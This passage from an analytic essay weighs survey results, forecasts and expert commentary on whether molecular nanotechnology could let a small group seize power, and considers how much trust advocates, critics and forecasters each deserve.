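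The median participant must have given molecular nanotech weapons at least a 25 per cent chance of existing by 2100, since weapons must exist before they can kill anyone. That is high compared with Snodin's later guesses. His median date of 2110 and his 20 to 70 per cent chance of feasibility together imply a 10 to 35 per cent chance that the technology arrives by 2110, whether or not it then causes harm. People who attend a conference on catastrophes probably worry more than average. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, which would raise the medians if some of the blanks meant zero. Their report does not give the number of people who answered.

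The survey also measured deaths, but a successful coup might kill very few people. Totalitarian world government was not on the list, although several participants added it when asked what was missing.

Other assessments have the same gap. In *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (2008), Phoenix and Mike Treder wrote that molecular manufacturing may pose several risks "of global scope and high probability". Phoenix described to GiveWell an arms race in which one nation might attack another's technical base to stop it from getting nanofactories first. GiveWell mentioned small groups only as possible terrorists. Snodin gave a 70 per cent chance of very dramatic effects if the technology arrived within 20 years and before transformative AI. He was thinking mainly of widely available weapons, new weapons for states and faster computers. He thought some of the effects might be good, for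 example if states replaced nuclear weapons with something less likely to end civilisation.

Drexler told GiveWell that nanofactories could be built to make only a narrow range of products, and he thought it would be very hard to convert one without tools as capable as an unrestricted factory. This could stop a customer from printing weapons, but it would not stop the people who built the first nanofactory, who are the small group the argument is about.

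Hardly any chemists or security specialists have assessed the claim that a nanofactory would let a small group seize a state. None of GiveWell's five interviewees was a military specialist or a scholar of coups. Moriarty told GiveWell that few nanoscientists knew Drexler's work well, and Snodin had the impression that most researchers in relevant fields had never heard of atomically precise manufacturing. Researchers who study nanotechnology governance have mostly avoided the subject on purpose. Miles Brundage, a technology policy researcher, told Beckstead in 2014 that many of them knew the Drexler–Smalley dispute and took it as a warning against worrying about the distant future, so they worked on nearer problems such as nanoparticle safety. Forethought's researchers have studied coups in detail, but they wrote about robot factories and AI in existing armies and did not assess the chemistry.

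Anyone who calls the scenario credible is relying on their own judgement that a small group could use molecular manufacturing to seize power. Experts have not endorsed that claim, but their lack of support does not indicate that they have examined and rejected it.

### How much weight to give each group

Advocates know the technical details best, but many have money, patents or a life's work at stake. Their reports of experimental results deserve a fair amount of trust because another laboratory can check them. Their forecasts deserve less. Freitas and Merkle, for example, suggested that the first nanofactory might arrive by 2019, and it did not. Advocates are most convincing when they admit something inconvenient. Allis, for example, had good reason to promise molecular machines but chose to write about structures that do not move.

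Some of the older critics' objections depend on a design that advocates have since given up. The British academies' dismissal of self-replicating robots, for example, has little bearing on a stationary factory. But Moriarty's doubts about materials and Jones's worries about friction and unstable surfaces apply to any machine that builds by mechanosynthesis. Both men also conceded points to Drexler when they thought he was right, which is a good reason to take their remaining objections seriously.

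Forecasters without laboratory experience can still define a question well and notice when two people are answering different questions. Snodin did this better than the official reviews, and his training was closer to the subject than most forecasters' is. But his numbers summarise his own reading and about nine months of full-time thought, so they can't be used to predict how often a reaction will fail. The survey participants' numbers are even less informative, because nobody knows what most of them had read.

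There are also fewer independent opinions than documents, because several of the documents draw on Drexler or Smalley. 80,000 Hours takes its figure from Snodin, who took the concept and much of the technical case from Drexler. GiveWell relied heavily on Drexler as well, and the British academies took their main objections from Smalley.
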